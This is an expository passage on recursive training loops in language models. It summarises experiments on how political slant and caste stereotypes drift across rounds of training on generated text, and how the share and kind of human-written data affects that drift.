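Two experiments on political slant suggest that the human text in the training loop matters as much as the generator. Wang and colleagues started with 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They trained GPT-2 on these articles, had it write the same number of new ones, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% in the first model's output to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round. The model always chose the likeliest next word, which is the riskiest method in Taori and Hashimoto's analysis.

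Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round cut the right-leaning share to about 42% after ten rounds, and keeping all the earlier training data had nearly the same effect. Both methods also largely prevented the decline in text quality.

In a second version, all the human-written articles came from centrist outlets. Even with 10% human-written articles in each round, the share of centrist text rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The human-written articles were all centrist by the same labels, so the generated text moved closer to its source, though Wang and colleagues count the rise as a failure to prevent amplification. The result shows that human text keeps a model close to that text's own slant, whatever it is.

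Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, varied the slant of the human text by making five sets of posts by US senators, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. In each of 20 rounds, a new base model with one to two billion parameters learned from a pool of human and generated posts, then added its own posts to it. The loop reduced the slant when the human posts were extreme in either direction. It increased the slant when they were moderately left-wing, and reversed it when they were moderately right-wing.

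A pull toward one point slightly left of center would produce all of these results, even though they look contradictory. Extreme posts on both sides would move inward, posts between the center and that point would move further left, and posts just right of center would cross to the left. If the same happens with stereotypes, one generator could strengthen a caste stereotype in a corpus where it is weak and weaken it in a corpus where it is strong. A result from one set of seeds would then not predict the result for another.

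### How much human text is enough

Kovač and colleagues also varied the share of generated posts entering the pool, though here they measured quality and diversity rather than bias. With ordinary tweets, a share of one sixteenth caused almost no change over 20 rounds. An eighth and a quarter caused progressively larger losses, and beyond a half the losses stopped growing. Generated text now makes up close to a quarter of the web, but no single threshold applies to all text, since some other collections, such as posts from selected Reddit forums, lost much less than the tweets did.

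Other studies disagree on whether human text stops the decline or only delays it. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity without stopping it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a more hopeful result, that errors can stay bounded if developers add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reports that the effects vary widely between settings and proves that models can sometimes deteriorate quickly even when the old data stays in the mixture.

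Human text matters most for groups that a corpus rarely mentions. Suppose a caste name appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a generator with no bias at all writes 10,000 new ones. The chance that the name appears in none of them is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next generator is trained only on those documents, it has no examples of the name to reproduce. In a corpus of millions of documents, chance alone would almost never remove a name this common. But a generator that favors more common surnames would make it rarer in every round, and only human text would bring it back.

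The added text probably also has to be the same kind as the text it is meant to correct. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the properties of one source rarely predicted changes in text generated for another. Only 3 of the 21 significant effects were between different sources. So a developer could not count on human-written encyclopedia articles to correct a drift in generated stories.

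Older crawls give developers a large supply of human text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that few pages contained AI-written text before 2022, so using pages from those years as seeds would exclude most text from earlier generators. But these seeds would also bring back the older web's stereotypes, and they contain nothing about later events.
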